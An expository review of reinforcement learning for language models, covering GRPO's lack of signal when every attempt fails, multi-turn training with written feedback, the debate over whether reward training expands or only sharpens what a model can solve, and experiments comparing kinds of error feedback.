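# Error feedback across turns in reinforcement learning: does self-correction expand what a language model can learn?

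## How a model is trained on its own attempts, and where feedback enters

In reinforcement learning from text feedback, a large language model attempts a problem, receives a written account of what went wrong, and tries again. The training procedure uses these attempts to adjust the model. More commonly, the model receives only a score, usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Scores are easy to produce, but a 0 does not show where the mistake is. Under the usual method, a model that scores 0 on every attempt at a problem learns nothing from that problem.

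A model can also use written feedback without any training. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that writes a patch, runs the tests, reads the error messages and revises. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, don't change, so it doesn't carry what it learned into the next task. If a developer later trains the model on the failed and successful runs, the same error messages change the weights and affect what the model does from then on.

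### Learning from a score

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on all the text before it. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Researchers therefore treat the model in training as a *policy*, written π(y | x), which gives the probability of answer y to prompt x. A complete answer sampled from the policy during training is called a *rollout*.

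A program can score a rollout on some tasks. For mathematics it compares the final answer with a known one, and for code it runs tests. It doesn't check the reasoning, so a right answer reached through bad reasoning still gets a score of 1.

The usual way to turn such scores into learning is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, PPO, needs an additional model to estimate how well the policy ought to do on a question. GRPO samples several answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the yardstick. With a group of G rollouts and rewards r₁ to r_G, the *advantage* of rollout i is

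Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + … + r_G) / G.

Suppose two of eight answers are right. The average reward is 0.25, so each right answer has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The update raises or lowers the log-probability of each rollout in proportion to its advantage. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. If a 500-token solution is wrong because of a single arithmetic token, the other 499 tokens also get −0.25.

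The original GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Many later implementations drop this division because it can make the updates unstable when a question is very easy or very hard and the standard deviation is therefore small (see the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) uses the undivided form above.

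### When every attempt fails

If all eight answers are wrong, the average is 0 and every advantage is 0 − 0. The question contributes nothing to the update. The same happens when all eight are right. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, make this exact for right-or-wrong rewards. They prove that the original GRPO update on a question equals the group's standard deviation times the difference between two directions: the average direction that favours the right answers, minus the average direction that favours the wrong ones. With k right answers out of G, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G. For groups of eight that comes to 0.5 at an even split, 0.33 with a single success and zero with none. (Without the division the factor is the square of these numbers, so a lone success counts for even less.)

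How often does a group come out unanimous? If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance is pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ.

| Success rate per attempt | Groups of 8 with no update | Groups of 64 with no update |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99.2% | 93.8% |
| 0.01 | 92.3% | 52.6% |
| 0.10 | 43.0% | 0.1% |
| 0.50 | 0.8% | 0.0% |

So on a problem that the model solves once in a thousand tries, about 99.2% of groups of eight give no update. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with a record of how often Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, solved each one in 64 tries. At that model's success rates, 44% of groups of eight would give no update, as would 17% of groups of 64. These figures include both problems that are too hard and problems that are too easy. The model always solved 7.2% of the collection and never solved 4.0%. Bay and Yearick count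 the never-solved problems as giving no update at any group size, which is a little too strong, because a problem with a true success rate of 0.001 would show no success in 64 tries about 94% of the time.

*Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls the region of near-zero success the "dead zone". On the paper's set of hard problems, ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% even with 16 attempts at each. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared saved versions of a model and found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems with no successful rollout and the model's relative performance. I would not infer much about causation from that correlation alone, because a weaker model fails more problems regardless of why it is weak.

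Some methods address groups in which every answer fails without using text feedback. One is to sample more answers, though a success rate of 0.001 requires very large groups. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong and samples replacements, which avoids wasted updates but doesn't help the model solve the hard problem. A third approach changes how answers are scored. GRPO gives no signal when all answers fail because it subtracts the group's average reward from each reward. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) instead gives every right answer +1 and every wrong one −1, so a group of eight failures pushes the policy away from all eight answers. The paper proves that, on average, this raises the chance of at least one success in a group, provided that success is possible. But the average update is proportional to the gradient of the success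 rate, which contains the success rate as a factor. At 0.001, the update is small compared with the noise from eight samples, and the policy can move towards many other wrong answers.

Now suppose that the model reads a critique of each failed answer, and that its second attempt succeeds with probability 0.10. The chance that a group of eight second attempts contains a success is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%, compared with 0.8% for eight attempts at the bare question. Without critiques, a group would need about 840 attempts to reach the same chance. The feedback loop needs sixteen rollouts and eight critiques, so it could use much less compute even if the critic is expensive to run. This result depends on the assumed jump from 0.001 to 0.10, which in turn depends on the critique and on the model reading it.

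### The loop, turn by turn

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, set out the procedure as follows.

1. The trainer draws a question, x₀.
2. The policy samples a first answer, y₀.
3. The checker scores that answer and returns a reward, r₀.
4. A feedback provider, which may be a person, a program or another model, looks at the question and the answer and writes feedback, c₀.
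5. The trainer combines question, answer and feedback into an extended prompt, x₁.
6. The same policy, with the same weights, samples a revised attempt, y₁. The checker scores it against the original question and returns r₁.

Each attempt is one *turn*. The loop can run for more turns, and it often stops early once an answer is right.

In these experiments, the learner was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the feedback came from Qwen3-235B, an Alibaba model about thirty times larger. Each critique was under 200 words and ended with a verdict. The extended prompt instructed the learner to write a new solution without mentioning the critique or its earlier attempt, so that the new answer would stand alone.

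One of the tasks was to find the shortest path through a small grid with blocked cells. In an example from partway through training, the learner answers that no path exists. The critique shows that the cell below the second one is open, and the revised attempt gives the correct route: right, down, down, down. Song and colleagues report that a model trained on scores alone kept answering "infeasible" whatever the grid, and they credit feedback with getting the learner past this answer. The example is less impressive because the critique also lists every cell on the route, so the learner only had to turn coordinates into directions.

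### Two objectives

The loop produces two rewards, and a trainer has to decide what to maximise. The *multi-turn objective* is the expected total over all turns:

J_multi = E[r₀ + r₁ + …].

The *single-turn objective* is the expected reward of an answer to the bare question, with no earlier attempt or feedback in view:

J_single = E[R(x₀, y)], with y drawn from π(· | x₀).

Here R is the checker's score. The single-turn objective describes what most users want, which is a good answer the first time.

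Training on the total can improve the second answer without improving the first. Song and colleagues used GRPO to train one model on single answers to the grid task and another over two turns. The single-answer model got 38.5% of its answers right. The two-turn model got 83.6% right on its second attempt, after feedback, but only 38.4% on its first.

The formula suggests one reason. When the episode stops at the first correct answer, as in most of these experiments, the total is 1 whether the model succeeds at once or needs the critique, so the total alone does not favor succeeding sooner. However, the split does not always occur. On another puzzle, which asks for the distance from each cell in a grid of ones and zeros to the nearest zero, two-turn training raised first-answer accuracy to 95.0%, compared with 12.5% for single-turn training. Both turns use the same weights, so what the model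 learns on one can carry over to the other.

A trainer can also pursue both objectives on purpose. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) uses the revised attempts to improve the answers the policy gives without feedback, and adds a separate GRPO term that rewards the revised attempts.

### Feedback that is still there in use

Which objective makes sense depends largely on where the feedback comes from. Hübotter and colleagues train on programming problems where a failed attempt returns an error message, such as one for division by zero, with the line number and the input that caused it. A coding agent that can run its own programs will see the same messages when deployed, so the skill of reading them is useful in itself. But a teacher's critique, or a comment from a judge model that the developer runs only during training, is *privileged information*, which the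 model has in training but won't have in use.

Whether feedback counts as privileged information depends more on the setting than on the wording. A failed unit test is ordinary feedback for an agent with a terminal, but privileged information for a chatbot that cannot run code. Even where feedback is available, a developer may want the model to do without it, since a program that works the first time saves a round of debugging. Hübotter and colleagues use the error messages in training but evaluate the answers the model gives without them.

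Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, an announcement of a commercial coding model, gives an example with both sorts of text. During a long task, the model calls a tool that does not exist, receives a "Tool not found" error, as it would in ordinary use, and continues. For training, the engineers also insert a hint at the faulty turn that lists the available tools, which no user would supply. They then train the model to bring its probabilities without the hint closer to its probabilities with it. Cursor gives no figure for how much the technique contributed.

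### Three questions

Feedback does not always produce a correct retry, because a critique can be wrong or too vague to act on, and a weak model may fail to use a good one. Some retries would also have succeeded without feedback, so they should be compared with second attempts made without it. The comparison should also account for how much of the answer the feedback contained.

Only a model's first answers, given without any feedback, can show whether the gain survives when feedback is removed, preferably on problems that were not in the training set. The grid task shows why a high score on second attempts is not enough.

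Training may improve a model's first answers only by making it give more reliably an answer it already gave occasionally. To test whether training also lets the model solve problems it could not solve before through repeated sampling, researchers compare pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, before and after training at large k. If the untrained model has a success rate of 0.001 on a problem, a thousand samples would include a right answer about 63% of the time. Training that made the model solve this problem on every attempt would greatly reduce the sampling needed, but the untrained model could already find the answer.

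## Whether reward alone teaches a model anything it could not already do

Since early 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether reinforcement learning from scores can teach a language model to solve new problems or only *sharpens* it, so that it usually gives right answers it used to give occasionally. Nearly all the experiments below reward the model for a correct final answer or a passed test and show it no text about its mistakes. Their results are the baseline that any method with feedback has to beat.

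### Counting successes over many attempts

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Nobody knows p, so an experimenter samples n answers, counts the c right ones and computes

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain no right one. Take 10 samples with 2 right answers, and k = 3. Of the 120 possible groups of three, 56 contain no right answer, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120, or 0.53. Putting the observed success rate of 0.2 into the first formula gives 0.49. That shortcut comes out too low on average, and the counting formula does not.

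Allowing many attempts per problem (a large k) separates what a model can do at all from what it does reliably. Suppose model A always solves half the problems in a test and never solves the rest, while model B solves each problem 5% of the time. With one attempt per problem, A solves 50% and B averages 5%. With a hundred attempts, A still solves 50%, but B solves an average of 99.4% at least once. If training turned B into A, most users would be very pleased, but the model could no longer solve half the problems.

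A language model gives every possible next token a probability above zero, so every finite answer has some chance of appearing. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that training can therefore only raise the probability of a right answer from negligible to noticeable. For the same reason, *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers what a model can solve with a large but finite amount of compute. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a stricter kind of expansion, in which the original model must fail at every sampling budget, but no experiment could establish this. In practice, saying that a model "never" solves a problem means that it doesn't solve it within a particular budget. A model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a 1.2% success rate, because a model with that rate has about a 5% chance of failing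 that many times.

### The case for sharpening

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for the sceptics in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) before reinforcement learning (the base models) and after training with GRPO. They drew up to 1,024 answers per question on six test sets. The trained models did better with one attempt per question, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then moved ahead. On the Minerva test set, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The pattern was the same for programming problems and for mathematics questions with pictures.

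Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and used 821 other problems to test versions saved during training.

| GRPO steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | Test problems, 1 attempt | Test problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
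| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Coverage, the share of problems a model solves at least once, shrank even on the training problems. The choice of algorithm made little difference. With 256 attempts per problem, five alternatives to GRPO solved between 67.0% and 69.7% of the test problems, and a few of them slightly exceeded the base model's 69.1%. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 at least once before reinforcement learning and 19 afterwards, all of them among the original 23.

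AIME is an awkward test at large k because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so blind guessing would find the right one within 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning by hand. Of 25 very hard grade-school problems that the base model had solved, 24 had at least one solution with sound reasoning, as did 5 of the 6 hard AIME problems they could judge.

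At least one solution was read too generously. One of the two base-model solutions printed as correct examples adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 to twice 234 and gets 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the final answer is correct. The programming results are more reliable, since a program rarely passes a full set of tests by luck.

Pass@k can detect an expansion in what a model can solve, as one comparison by Yue and colleagues shows. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned by imitating long solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k they tried.

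### Why training on one's own samples might set a limit

GRPO makes no update when every answer sampled for a problem is wrong, so a hard problem can have no influence on training. Updates from easier problems still change the weights the model uses for every problem. They can make its rare correct answers to the hard problem even rarer, with no reward signal to counter the decline.

That explains how coverage can shrink, but it doesn't rule out growth. GRPO samples from the current policy, which changes with every update, rather than from the base model. If practice on easier problems raises the success rate on a hard one from one in a million to one in a thousand, GRPO can start to find successes that sampling the base model would not have found in practice. The shrinkage may also be partly due to the training objective. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* changes that objective,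 and its models beat the base model at very large k in most of the settings tested, especially when training stopped early enough.

Two studies from late 2026 support sharpening, but both are weaker evidence than they appear. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) collected 29 grade-school problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose its most likely next token, and got right after training. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples. But it was right in 23.5% of single samples, and it solved 78% of the problems within eight. The model only sometimes missed these problems, so the result is weak evidence about problems it hardly ever solves.

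Du and colleagues rewarded correct answers only when they appeared inside a marked wrapper. In one run with a related 1.5B model, accuracy on grade-school problems rose by 23 points when the wrapper was required, but by only 5 points when the grader ignored it. Most of the apparent progress therefore came from putting the answer inside the wrapper. Training for 2,000 more steps did raise accuracy without the wrapper rule, from 30.0% to 40.8%.

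*What Broke & Why* (2026) takes the sceptical view that reinforcement learning "does not expand" what a model can do. Its evidence is a run on Qwen3-14B in which pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. The test had 30 problems, so the base model solved 20 and the trained model solved 19.

### ProRL and the "invisible leash"

The usual counterexample is ProRL, a 2025 recipe for much longer training, developed partly at Nvidia. It starts from a 1.5B model and combines GRPO with measures to keep the policy exploring, including a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model and periodic resets of that copy. According to the 2026 survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, the ProRL paper reported lasting expansion in what the model could do on some hard programming tasks and unfamiliar puzzles, and plateaus on others.

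Wu and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on ProRL, then tested ProRL's own models. They checked which questions the base and trained models each answered correctly at least once, allowing 1,024 to 8,192 attempts on most test sets. The second version of the ProRL model solved 48 questions that the base model had not, but failed on 175 that the base model had solved. Thirty-nine of the 48 were outside mathematics.

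Chance accounts for some of this. A question that a model solves about once in a thousand tries may be solved in one run and not in the next, so comparing two runs of the same model would also show gains and losses. But those would be about equal in number, unlike the 48 and 175 here.

Results varied by task. On a hard graph-colouring task, the trained model got 96% right at the first attempt and the base model 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, the trained model scored 28% with one attempt and the base model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the base model was ahead, at 40% to 30%. On three other puzzles, including a larger graph-colouring task, the first ProRL model stayed ahead of the base model up to the largest number of attempts shown.

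Formatting details such as spaces and brackets may also account for some of the advantage first reported for ProRL. ProRL had trained on data from the same puzzle collection and had learned the format the checker required, while the base model often wrote usable answers in the wrong form. Wu and colleagues clarified the instructions and made the checker more tolerant before scoring the answers.

They also repeated the comparison with imitation in a more controlled experiment. They trained two copies of the same base model on the same problems, one on written solutions and the other with DAPO, the GRPO variant that replaces groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. With 256 attempts per problem, the copy trained on solutions matched or beat the base model on all six test sets, while the DAPO copy scored below the base model on four. On Minerva, the base model scored 63.2%, the copy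 trained on solutions 66.9% and the DAPO copy 55.2%.

### From no successes to a whole puzzle family

The clearest evidence for expansion is in *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025). The paper adapts an old browser game, Manufactoria, in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. The model must write the factory as a program in a small language the researchers invented, so its earlier training cannot have included solutions. In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept exactly the tapes that contain a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

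Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 0% at pass@128 on this family of puzzles. If it was sampled 128 times on each of the 100 test puzzles, its average success rate was very probably below 0.03%. Training with ordinary GRPO, which rewarded only programs that passed every test case, made no progress.

Sun and colleagues then trained in two stages. First they rewarded the share of test cases passed. If seven programs in a group of eight pass three tests out of ten and the other passes four, the better program has an advantage of about +0.09, where the strict reward would have given all eight zero. Progress levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than 1% of programs fully correct. They then switched to the strict reward. Success barely changed for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly, and the model solved the whole family.

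The result is hard to reconcile with the claim that reinforcement learning only makes a model do more often what it already did occasionally. The base model might have written a correct program eventually, but nobody could have used that ability, and training with the strict reward did not bring it out.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether what the model learned carries over to other problems, using another task, writing programs that simulate bouncing balls. After training on single skills, the model solved 60–70% of problems that combined two of those skills in ways it had not practised, up from almost none. It still solved almost none of the problems that needed a different kind of solution.

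*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that training expanded what five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters could solve in ordinary competition mathematics. Each round of the method starts by sampling 256 answers per training problem to find the problems the model rarely or never solves. The model is then fine-tuned on 20 to 43 solutions that a teacher model wrote for problems near that limit, and trained with GRPO on problems of a suitable difficulty. After three rounds, pass@256 had risen by 9.8 points on average, while plain reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The base models had left 538 test problems unsolved after 256 attempts, counting each model's failures separately. Training made 226 of these solvable, but 350 problems were unsolved at the end, so the models must have lost 38 that they could solve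 before. That is about six gains for each loss, whereas ProRL had more than three losses for each gain.

The teacher's solutions bring in reasoning from outside the model, and Yue and colleagues had already found that imitation expands coverage. Cai and colleagues did not include a comparison model that only imitated the teacher, so we cannot tell from their results how much the teacher contributed and how much reinforcement learning did.

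The starting scores are also suspiciously low. Qwen2.5-7B scored 17.7% on the standard test MATH500 with one attempt per problem, but 34.5% when Yue and colleagues tested it. Several of the models scored zero on AIME with one attempt. A model that writes good solutions in the wrong form, or doesn't finish them, would also score low. Three rounds of training with 60 to 103 worked examples seem more likely to fix those problems than to teach much new mathematics.

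### What would reconcile the results

**Task type** explains part of the disagreement. Base models have read a great deal of mathematics and ordinary code, so they often produce a right answer somewhere in thousands of samples, which leaves few new problems for training to make solvable. Manufactoria programs, by contrast, were new to the model. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports something similar for spatial puzzles in images, where training succeeded although the base model produced almost no valid solutions. Images alone don't explain that success, because Yue and colleagues found that training on illustrated mathematics questions only sharpened what the model could already do.

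Reward alone may be more able to teach a model something new when a task has many steps. If a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities by making the individual steps reliable enough to combine.

Results from *agents*, models that act step by step in an environment, fit this account. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that trained models continued to outperform base models as k grew, on several tasks and with three algorithms. But agents read the environment's replies as they act, so these experiments don't isolate the effect of reward.

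*KARL* (2026) claims that training expanded what a search agent could do, because the trained model did better with two attempts than its base model did with sixteen. Sharpening alone, which makes a model more reliable at tasks it could already sometimes solve, could produce the same result. For example, if training raised the success rate per attempt from 5% to 40%, the chance of at least one success would be 64% in two attempts, compared with 56% in sixteen attempts before training.

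**Length of training** also matters, but it cannot settle the dispute. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that early training narrows a model's range by exploiting answers the model already favours, and that prolonged training widens it again. The Manufactoria result fits this proposal, because performance stayed flat for a long stretch before it jumped, and anyone who stopped after 400 steps would have reported a failure. In other runs, longer training reduced coverage, as it does at every later checkpoint in the table above. When Wu and colleagues followed a DAPO run for 300 steps, coverage of one set of olympiad problems fell from 88.0% to 79.7%, and an early gain on AIME 2025 became a loss. ProRL trained for longer, and its model still lost more solvable questions than it gained.

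**Some outside structure that makes the first success possible** has the best experimental support. In Manufactoria, with the same model, puzzles and algorithm, training made no progress without partial credit and reached a complete solution with it. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026), a theoretical paper, helps explain why. When the only reward comes at the end, the number of attempts needed can grow exponentially with the length of the answer, and a check after every token reduces that number. In the 20-step example, a learner that can check each step needs about two tries per step, or 40 in all, instead of a million.

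How detailed a reward a model needs depends on how well it performs before training. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) trained models towards a chosen behaviour with either an all-or-nothing reward or a graded one. In a mathematics experiment, a model that began at 26.6% learned the behaviour with both rewards, while one that began at 3.9% learned it only with the graded reward. A smaller model that began at 0.3% reached only 7.0% even with the graded reward.

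Sun and colleagues found the same limit. On a harder Manufactoria family, partial credit rose a little and then levelled off, and the model never wrote a fully correct program. They also replaced partial credit with practice on easier puzzles. Practice on matching colour patterns led to near-complete success on the original family, but practice on puzzles of similar difficulty that treat the colours as digits of a number did not.

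## What each kind of feedback adds to a second attempt

Feedback on a failed attempt can contain almost nothing or almost everything. Suppose a model must write a function that averages a list of numbers and returns 0 for an empty list, and its program crashes when the list is empty. The feedback could take any of these forms:

| Kind of feedback | Example |
|---|---|
| Bare verdict | "Incorrect." |
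| Error message | "Division by zero, line 3." |
| Counterexample | "For the empty list, the function should return 0. It crashed." |
| Step-by-step critique | "Line 2 adds up the numbers correctly. Line 3 divides by the length of the list, which can be 0. Handle that case first." |
| Correct answer | The finished function |

The order is approximate because the correct answer to a programming problem is the whole solution, while the correct answer to a mathematics problem is often a single number, which may help less than a good critique. The experiments below measure only whether later attempts succeed and don't train the model on any of this feedback.

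### A bare verdict

A model told that its answer is incorrect gets one piece of information and another attempt, and the extra attempt can help more than the information. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares models' revisions with and without outside feedback. On naturalistic examples, a large model resolved the problem in 70% of cases without feedback and 89% with it, so the feedback itself added only 19 points. A small model's rate rose from 26% to 53% with feedback.

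In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) made a similar comparison for several levels of detail in the feedback. They tested GPT-4 on four puzzles, with 100 instances of each puzzle and about 15 attempts per instance, and used a reliable program to check the answers. In Game of 24, the model combines four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, it must give connected points different colours. In Blocksworld, it plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with disguised names.

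| Puzzle | Single attempt | Bare verdict | First error | All errors | 15 fresh samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 36% | 38% | – | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 38% | 37% | 34% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 60% | 87% | 83% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 10% | 8% | 6% | 9% |

For the last column, the researchers asked GPT-4 the same question 15 times without showing it any of its failures, and let the program pick out any right answer. Bare verdicts did better than this repeated sampling on Game of 24, worse on Blocksworld and about the same on the other two puzzles. With 100 instances per puzzle, gaps of eight points could easily be due to chance, so the verdicts had no clear benefit beyond the extra attempts. They also used more tokens, because each new prompt contained all the earlier attempts.

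### Error messages and failed tests

Informative feedback is easier to get in programming. *FeedbackEval* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave five models one chance to repair each of 572 faulty Python programs. The models repaired 53.1% on average when told only that the code was wrong, and 57.9% when given a report of the failed tests, including the expected outputs. With warnings from pylint, a tool that inspects code without running it, they repaired 49.2%.

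One example suggests why the warnings could do harm. A function call passed one argument too many. When given the test report, which included an error trace pointing to the mismatch, the model removed the extra argument. When given Pylint's warning about unused arguments, it made a partial correction that left the fatal call in place. The warning was accurate but drew attention to the wrong thing. A model can also misread a report that does concern the real fault. Tayal and colleagues note that models may blame the wrong cause even after receiving accurate output from a tool.

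The benefit of test reports depends on what they contain. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of an earlier version of the experiment with two of the models. In Python, test reports again beat the bare message, by about three points for GPT-4o and four for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But in Java, on 50 programs with logical faults, there was no significant difference between the two kinds of feedback. The researchers suspect that the Java reports were less informative. The Java tests checked only whether a condition was true, and when such a test fails, it doesn't normally show what value the program produced. The small sample could also have hidden a modest benefit.

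How much feedback helps also depends on the type of mistake. *PROBE* (2026), a test of code generation in several programming languages, finds that compiler messages help most with errors such as a missing import or an undeclared variable, where the message is nearly an instruction. Programs that compile but crash or produce wrong results are harder to repair, and their error messages can be less informative.

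### Counterexamples

A counterexample is a specific input that the attempt handles wrongly. Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Counterexamples as Feedback for Agent Self-Correction*, tested this feedback on regular expressions, which are short patterns that describe sets of strings. For example, the pattern [0-9]+ matches any run of digits. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview wrote a pattern from an English description, and a program tested it on 12 strings it should accept and 12 it should reject. After a failure, the model was shown up to two strings its pattern had wrongly rejected and up to two it had wrongly accepted.

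Within four attempts, the model solved 27 of the 30 tasks (90%). It solved 8 (27%) when the researchers asked it in general terms to correct itself, 7 (23%) when they told it only how many tests had failed, and 5 (17%) with a single attempt. The experiment was small, with one model and 30 tasks, but the gap between 27 and 8 is too large to attribute to chance.

However, the counterexamples came from the same 24 strings used to judge success. Three rounds of feedback could reveal up to half of them, so a pattern might pass by handling those strings without being correct in general. In a longer run with up to seven attempts, the model passed all 24 tests on every task. Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy then searched for other strings on which the model's patterns disagreed with the reference patterns, and gave it up to two more attempts to fix its patterns. At the end, only 23 of the 30 patterns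 (77%) had no known disagreement with the reference.

Some of the counterexamples also seem to have revealed requirements that were missing from the task description. One task asked for strings that contain "dog", a character or a numeral. The model's first successful pattern accepted any string with "dog" in it, as the wording suggests. After the extra tests, the model narrowed the pattern to accept "dog" alone and reject longer strings such as "hotdog". The hidden reference apparently differed from the description, and the model could not have discovered this by reflection alone, which may partly explain why general requests for self-correction did so badly.

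### Critiques and correct answers

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, compared a verdict alone, a verdict with the correct answer, and a step-by-step critique as feedback. The test preceded their proposed training method, Critique-GRPO, and used models they had trained with ordinary GRPO. They sampled four answers to each of 4,000 mathematics questions, kept the questions on which all four were wrong, and asked the model to revise each answer. The table gives the share of these questions that the model solved in at least one revision.

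| Model, after GRPO | Questions failed four times | Bare verdict | Verdict and correct answer | Step-by-step critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 1,163 | 7.05% | 6.88% | 55.37% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 687 | 11.21% | 12.23% | 66.96% |
| Qwen3-8B | 150 | 8.67% | 10.67% | 20.00% |

For Qwen2.5-7B, those percentages come to 82, 80 and 644 questions. The experiment doesn't include fresh attempts without feedback, and the 7% for the bare verdict may be no higher than those would achieve. If a model solves a question 10% of the time, it has a 66% chance of failing four attempts in a row, and then a 34% chance of solving the question in four more. Lucky retries can't plausibly explain the 48-point gap between a verdict and a critique, since both conditions started from the same failures.

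Even when given the correct answer, GPT-4o wrote a valid critique for only 60.06% of Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues counted a critique as valid if it was usable and its closing verdict, "correct" or "incorrect", agreed with a rule-based check of the final answer. Most questions had several wrong answers, each with its own critique, and 95.1% of questions got at least one valid critique. Revisions that followed a valid critique succeeded 36.47% of the time, compared with 2.09% after a bare verdict.

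This standard doesn't test whether the critique found the real mistake, and Zhang and colleagues describe no check of that. In one of their examples, about a sphere inscribed in a cone, the model had used a false formula for the sphere's radius, r = Rh/(h + R), where R is the radius of the cone's base and h is its height. The denominator should contain the slant height in place of h. The critique wrongly attributes the error to ignoring a condition in the question, but the formula is false with or without that condition. The critique also recommends a correct method and states the final answer, 7/25. The model's revision was correct.

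In this example, the critique worked despite its account of the error. The success rates after critiques therefore measure the effect of the whole critique, not just of pointing out a mistake. A stronger model wrote the critiques with access to the answer, so they could include a method and the answer itself.

The poor result for the correct answer on its own is odd, because the checker looked only at the final answer and the model could have passed by copying it from the prompt. Evidently it seldom did. Zhang and colleagues explain that an answer without any reasoning gives the model little guidance, but the model needed no guidance to copy it. The prompt's instructions were to correct the errors identified in the critique and to reason step by step, but this critique listed no errors. I suspect the model usually went through much the same derivation again and reported the result. The checker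 is unlikely to be at fault, because it accepted a correct revision for more than half of these questions after a full critique.

### Locating the first error

Zhang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for detailed critiques. Suppose that a solution has L steps, each with S options, and that exactly one sequence of steps is right. There are Sᴸ possible sequences. A verdict of "incorrect" rules out only the sequence just tried, so the learner may have to try nearly all of them. A critique that identifies the first wrong step also establishes that every earlier step is right, so the learner can keep those steps and try another option at the faulty one. It then needs at most about S tries for each step, or S × L in all.

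With six steps and ten options per step, there are a million possible sequences, and a learner told only whether each attempt is correct will need about 500,000 attempts on average. If it also learns the position of the first error each time, it needs at most 55 attempts and about 28 on average. If the critique also gives the right option for that step, it needs at most seven. As in the earlier 20-step example, where a check after each step reduced a million attempts to about 40, the learner saves attempts because it can work out one step at a time.

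The argument assumes that the critique always locates the first error correctly, and that the learner keeps everything before that point and never repeats a failed option. It also assumes that there is only one right solution and that the learner chooses blindly among the options. Real problems often have many solutions, and a trained model concentrates on a few sensible steps, so the search is much smaller than Sᴸ even before any critique. The formula also gives a number of feedback rounds, whereas Zhang and colleagues allowed only one revision of each failed answer, so it can't predict a figure such as 55.37%. It does suggest why the correct answer might help no more than a verdict, since neither locates the mistake.

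Stechly and colleagues had already tested something close to this idea (see the "first error" column of the table above). Feedback on the first error raised GPT-4's success rate on Blocksworld from 60% to 87% and made no clear difference on the other three puzzles. Listing all the errors worked no better than giving only the first.

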